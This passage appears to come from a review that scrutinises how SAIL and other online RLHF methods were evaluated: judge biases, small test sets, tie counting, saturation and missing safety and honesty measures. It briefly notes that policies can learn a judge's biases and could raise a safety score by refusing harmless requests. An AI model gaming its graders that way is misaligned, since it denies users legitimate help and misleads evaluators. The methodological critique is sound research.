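Qian's judge was biased toward short essays, and the policy trained on its labels learned to write them. A biased judge can also distort the evaluation of a trained policy, and most papers on online RLHF use a language model as the judge. Using GPT-4, Ding and colleagues report that SAIL's win rate was up to 12.5 percentage points higher than DPO's. Wu and colleagues used the same base models and datasets and found gains of one to four points.

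### SAIL's tuning runs

Ding and colleagues named SAIL's three variants after the sources of the prompt, the responses and the label, in that order, with D for the dataset, P for the policy and R for a reward model. In SAIL-DDP, the policy relabels existing response pairs. SAIL-DPP adds pairs that the policy writes and labels, and SAIL-DPR adds pairs that the policy writes and a reward model labels.

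The first experiments used Qwen1.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each of the policy's responses with the response the dataset marks as better. Ding and colleagues tried many combinations of two settings, the share of new data and the coefficient of the added gradient terms. The table gives each variant's best improvement over DPO.

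| Variant | Win rate, points | Reward-model score | Implicit-reward gap on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL-DDP | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 |
| SAIL-DPP | +11.6 | +3.6 | +0.03 |
| SAIL-DPR | +11.4 | +6.3 | +0.03 |

A different variant does best on each measure. SAIL-DDP widened the implicit-reward gap most but improved the win rate least, and Ding and colleagues suspect that it overfits to responses like those in the dataset. SAIL-DPR had by far the largest gain in reward-model score, but the same reward model had labelled SAIL-DPR's new training pairs. The score therefore partly measures how well the policy learned to match the reward model's judgements, including its mistakes. Those judgements match the dataset's helpfulness labels only 78.1% of the time.

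Reporting the best of many settings also exaggerates the gains. If twenty settings are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of three points, the highest measured win rate will be about 5.6 points too high on average. DPO has neither of the two tuned hyperparameters, so its score was not inflated in this way.

### Results on Phi-3 and Llama 3

The larger experiments avoid this problem because Ding and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on the small model. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) for one pass over UltraFeedback. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 10, and the policy won only if its grade was higher than that of the dataset's preferred response.

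They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, which GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10.

| Model and training | Win rate | Reward-model score | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, original | 31.3% | 1,508 | 8.01 | 8.51 | 8.26 |
| Phi-3, DPO | 34.2% | 1,637 | 8.72 | 8.16 | 8.44 |
| Phi-3, SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 1,473 | 8.12 | 8.18 | 8.15 |
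| Phi-3, SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 2,090 | 9.16 | 7.93 | 8.55 |
| Phi-3, SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 2,495 | 8.68 | 8.05 | 8.37 |
| Llama 3, original | 34.0% | 1,434 | 8.31 | 7.89 | 8.10 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 39.1% | 1,685 | 8.67 | 7.43 | 8.05 |
| Llama 3, SAIL-DDP | 36.4% | 1,675 | 8.26 | 7.91 | 8.08 |
| Llama 3, SAIL-DPP | 50.4% | 2,051 | 8.78 | 7.89 | 8.33 |
| Llama 3, SAIL-DPR | 47.2% | 2,587 | 8.72 | 8.50 | 8.61 |

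SAIL-DPP and SAIL-DPR, the two variants that generate new responses, beat DPO's win rate by 8 to 13 points on both models. SAIL-DDP had a higher win rate than DPO on Phi-3 but fell 2.7 points short of it on Llama 3, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all three variants outperform DPO. SAIL-DPR again had the highest reward-model score on both models but a lower win rate than SAIL-DPP.

The MT-Bench results are less consistent. On Phi-3, only SAIL-DPP scored higher than DPO, by 0.11. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions, the difference between two MT-Bench averages has a standard error of about 0.24. SAIL-DPR's lead of 0.56 over DPO on Llama 3 would then be fairly convincing, but most of the other differences could be noise. Every trained version of Phi-3 did better than the original on the first turn and worse on the second, so preference training may have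 improved first answers while making follow-ups worse.

The original models' baseline scores may also be too low. Ding and colleagues did not use the prompt formats that the models' developers recommend, and they generated responses at reduced numerical precision. They give both as possible reasons why the original models scored below their published MT-Bench results. Some of the improvement from training could therefore come from the models learning an unfamiliar format. Learning the format would help DPO as well as SAIL, so it affects comparisons with the original models more than comparisons between methods.

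Ding and colleagues do not report error bars or the number of test prompts used for the win rates. SAIL-DPP's 11.3-point lead on Llama 3 would be about five standard errors with 1,000 prompts, but only 1.6 with 100.

### The missing comparison with iterative methods

The SAIL paper's experiments compare the method only with offline DPO and the original models, and its conclusion claims improvements only over those. The abstract says that SAIL "significantly improves alignment performance" over the best iterative methods, with minimal computational overhead, but the experiments don't compare SAIL with those methods. The paper leaves out iterative DPO and PPO to save computation, although two SAIL variants were much slower than DPO.

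Offline DPO is an easier baseline to beat than an online method, since fresh responses alone often improve a policy. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) gives this as the reason for comparing its method with iterative DPO, SPPO and another online method.

Vibhu Agrawal, one of Ding's coauthors, came closer to a fair test in a separate report on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In each round, DPO and SAIL both trained on pairs of responses generated by the previous round's model. This made DPO iterative, and the main difference between the methods was SAIL's sampling term. Agrawal reports that SAIL consistently did better than DPO at writing positive film reviews and answering questions. The coefficients that worked well were about 0.3 for the reviews and 0.1 for the questions.

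This is the most direct evidence that the sampling term can improve results beyond what fresh responses achieve alone. However, the tasks used simple automatic scores, such as a sentiment classifier's output or word overlap with a correct answer. The same scores served as the training reward, so the experiments do not show that people would prefer the results. Agrawal also left out PPO.

### A second team's results

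Wu and colleagues compared DPO, SAIL and their own version of SAIL with the reverse KL penalty. GPT-4 again judged each policy's responses against the dataset's preferred responses. The fifth column below counts each tie as half a win. The last column gives the average difference between the grades of the policy's responses and the preferred responses.

| Dataset and model | Method | Wins | Ties | Wins plus half of ties | Grade difference |
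|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen 0.5B | DPO | 26% | 14% | 33% | −2.21 |
| | SAIL | 29% | 0% | 29% | −2.00 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 43% | 6% | 46% | −0.89 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 0.5B | DPO | 0% | 7% | 3.5% | −2.58 |
| | SAIL | 1% | 8% | 5% | −2.11 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 3% | 18% | 12% | −1.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 | DPO | 11% | 15% | 18.5% | −1.16 |
| | SAIL | 15% | 60% | 45% | −0.15 |
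| | SAIL with penalty | 30% | 40% | 50% | −0.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 | DPO | 22% | 24% | 34% | −0.93 |
| | SAIL | 23% | 29% | 37.5% | −0.70 |
| | SAIL with penalty | 34% | 29% | 48.5% | −0.23 |

Counting only wins, SAIL led DPO by one point on Llama 3 and four on Phi-3 in Wu and colleagues' tests, compared with 11.3 and 12.5 for the best variant in Ding and colleagues' tests. The two teams may not have tested the same method. Wu and colleagues do not name the variant they used, but they list reward models among their training tools, which suggests something close to SAIL-DPR. If their code follows their printed algorithm, it also lacks the sampling term, which would make their version of SAIL the same as DPO on fresh responses.

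The two teams' results for ordinary DPO also differ. DPO's win rate on Llama 3 was 39.1% in Ding and colleagues' experiments and 22% in Wu and colleagues'. On Phi-3, the rates were 34.2% and 11%. The 23-point difference on Phi-3 is larger than any improvement over DPO in either paper, so only comparisons within the same paper are meaningful.

### Whether a one-point gap means anything

Wu and colleagues do not give the number of test prompts for these runs, but their results suggest there were 100. Every win and tie rate is a whole percentage, even though the tables print one decimal place, and the grade differences on UltraFeedback, printed to three decimals, are all exact hundredths.

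With 100 prompts, the one-point gap on Llama 3 comes from a single response. The standard error of the difference is about six points if the two results are independent, so the data are consistent with anything from a large advantage for DPO to a large one for SAIL. Confirming a true one-point gap would take roughly 13,000 prompts. The four-point gap on Phi-3 is also less than one standard error.

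Counting each tie as half a win changes these results. On Phi-3, SAIL's lead over DPO grows from 4 points to 26.5, because SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons and lost 25%, while DPO lost 74%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SAIL's 3-point lead becomes a 4-point deficit. A win rate given without ties and losses, the only kind Ding and colleagues report, can therefore hide a large improvement or suggest one that depends on how ties are counted.

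The results for the penalty are stronger. It raised the win rate in all four comparisons, by 14 percentage points on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 2, 15 and 11 points on UltraFeedback. Two of these gains are more than two standard errors if there were 100 prompts. The standard errors cover only the choice of test prompts, and another training run with a different random seed could change the results further. The gain for Phi-3 is again less clear, because the penalised version also lost slightly more often than plain SAIL (30% against 25%) and had a lower average grade.

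In other tests, Wu and colleagues trained only the model's last layer, to match the log-linear policies in their theory. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty.

| Model | DPO: wins / losses | SAIL: wins / losses | SAIL with $\gamma = 0.1$: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1% / 91% | 1% / 93% | 3% / 83% |
| Phi-3 | 13% / 37% | 16% / 40% | 23% / 43% |
| Llama 3 | 0% / 93% | 5% / 69% | 13% / 59% |

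On Phi-3, the penalty turned some ties into wins and others into losses. It helped more clearly on Llama 3, but DPO won none of its comparisons there, so it was a very weak baseline. On Qwen, a smaller penalty of 0.01 gave the highest win rate, 4%.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) is an example of more careful testing. It compares its method, DAR, with online and offline DPO on 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts, repeats each run with three random seeds, and plots 95% confidence intervals.

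### Longer answers and familiar styles

A large test set reduces random error but does nothing about a judge's consistent biases. The best known is length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}.$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 50% of the time when the shorter one is better has a length bias of 30 points. Its overall accuracy depends on how often the longer answer is better in the test. It is 71% if the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and 59% if that share is 30%.

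The same paper found this kind of dependence for a related bias, towards answers that contain more information. Its judges, comparing answers about images, were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was the wrong choice in 50%.

People also tend to like longer answers, so a model judge's length bias should be compared with theirs. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the judges favoured longer responses more often than people did.

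Response length could account for some of SAIL's gains. Ding and colleagues asked their judge to avoid length bias on PKU-SafeRLHF, but they did not correct the win rates for length. Neither their results tables nor Wu and colleagues' tables include response lengths. Correcting for length removed nearly all of the gain from self-rewarding with the instruction-trained Mistral, and that gain had been about as large as SAIL-DPP's lead over DPO.

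AlpacaEval 2.0 provides a length-corrected win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's response if both responses were equally long. According to *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, this rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. The correlation is good evidence that the rate can rank models of very different ability, but weaker evidence that it can rank two versions of one model, especially if one was trained on labels from a similar judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 also has only 805 prompts. If two models have simple win rates near 40% and their results are independent, the difference between those rates has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

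Judges may also favour text like their own. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which leading models recognised and preferred their own outputs. Models that were better at recognising their outputs had a stronger preference for them, and fine-tuning strengthened both effects. In tests with images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every representative model it examined, though relatively little in GPT-4o. The bias can extend to related models. Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with response-writing models from the same family and found self-preference in nine of the twelve pairings, particularly when the judges assessed overall quality and naturalness.

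A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse the two. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of quality, such as human labels, questions with checkable answers or verdicts from models that wrote neither response.

For SAIL, the main risk is that the judge's preferences match those in the training data. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, and both teams graded responses with the prompt used to create the dataset. A high win rate therefore partly shows that the policy learned GPT-4's preferences. DPO also benefits because it was trained on the same labels, but the test may favour whichever method pushes the policy furthest towards those preferences.

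### Scores near the top and bottom of the scale

A benchmark is saturated when most models score too high on it to be distinguished. MT-Bench was already nearly saturated in the SAIL experiments. Phi-3 averaged 9.16 out of 10 on the first turn after SAIL-DPP training, so most of its answers must have scored 9 or 10, and further improvements would barely change the average.

Win rates understate improvement when the opponent is too strong. For the small Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose only from 0% with DPO to 3% with the penalised version of SAIL, while the average grade difference roughly halved, from −2.58 to −1.30. The policy had improved considerably by the judge's grades, but it still lost most of its comparisons.

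Safety scores can also saturate, and near the top of a scale the failure rate is often more informative than the score. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 89.9% to 92.2%, but its unacceptable responses fell by almost a quarter.

### Safety over the rounds

Neither SAIL paper shows whether the policies became safer. PKU-SafeRLHF has harmlessness labels, and Ding and colleagues include a prompt for judging harmlessness, but their win rates come mainly from the helpfulness prompt. That prompt lists nine factors, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, but none concerns harm, so a detailed, polite answer to a dangerous request could do well on all nine. Wu and colleagues describe their results on this dataset as a test of the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a single win rate cannot show whether one improved at the expense of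 the other.

Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding runs did measure safety separately. The table gives GPT-5's verdicts for runs with ordinary training prompts.

| Model | Acceptable responses at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 45.4% |

Qwen-2.5-7B's safety score improved by 2.2 points in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.3 in the third. A fourth model, Qwen-3-4B, also improved and finished at nearly 97%. Safety rose modestly in three models and collapsed in one. The initial scores would not have predicted which one, since Llama-3.2-3B started higher than Qwen-2.5-7B.

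These runs trained for safety, so they do not show what happens to safety when a policy trains itself to be helpful, which is more common. No people checked GPT-5's verdicts. A policy may also be able to raise a score that measures only safety by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

There is less evidence from human raters. Guo and colleagues' raters clearly preferred the online DPO policy on harmlessness, but a separate model had labelled the policy's responses, so this result supports online AI feedback rather than self-labelling. Yuan and colleagues compared self-rewarded models by hand in a small study, but did not score safety separately.

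Methods can also rank differently on safety and helpfulness, a difference that a single average across tasks would hide. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, DAR earned the highest AI-generated rewards on helpfulness and summarisation. On harmlessness, it did about as well as GRPO, and both beat PPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning method.

### Better answers or better alignment

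Mikhailov and colleagues had human annotators compare the same pairs of responses on several criteria. The annotations show that an ordinary preference can reveal little about whether a response is safe or truthful.

| Criterion | Pairs in which people saw no difference |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 13.8% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Safety | 94.6% |

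People preferred one response overall in 86% of pairs but saw a difference in safety in only about 5%. A policy could therefore win many more comparisons on prompts like these without becoming safer. Many of the prompts came from AlpacaEval, which papers on self-training often use, and ordinary requests seldom give a model a chance to cause harm. Prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers would produce fewer ties on safety. The truthfulness figure also ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish, so it depends heavily on the responses and annotators in each language.

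Model judges had particular difficulty with safety. Mikhailov and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones. A rule that always answers "tie" scores 39.4% on safety. Eight of the twelve judges scored lower, partly because some often failed to give a usable verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 46.1%, and GPT-5 scored 45.3%. Asking judges to explain their verdicts did not reliably help, because they could justify verdicts that people disagreed with.

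SAIL, its penalised version and Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarded models have no separate honesty scores, so their results cannot show whether honesty rose or fell during training. UltraFeedback's grading prompt mentions truthfulness and honesty, but it combines them with helpfulness and instruction-following in a single grade. A policy's grade can therefore rise because it became more helpful, even if its honesty stayed the same or got worse. Zhu and colleagues' factual tests come closer to measuring honesty, but they test what a model knows, and honesty also requires it to admit what it does not know.
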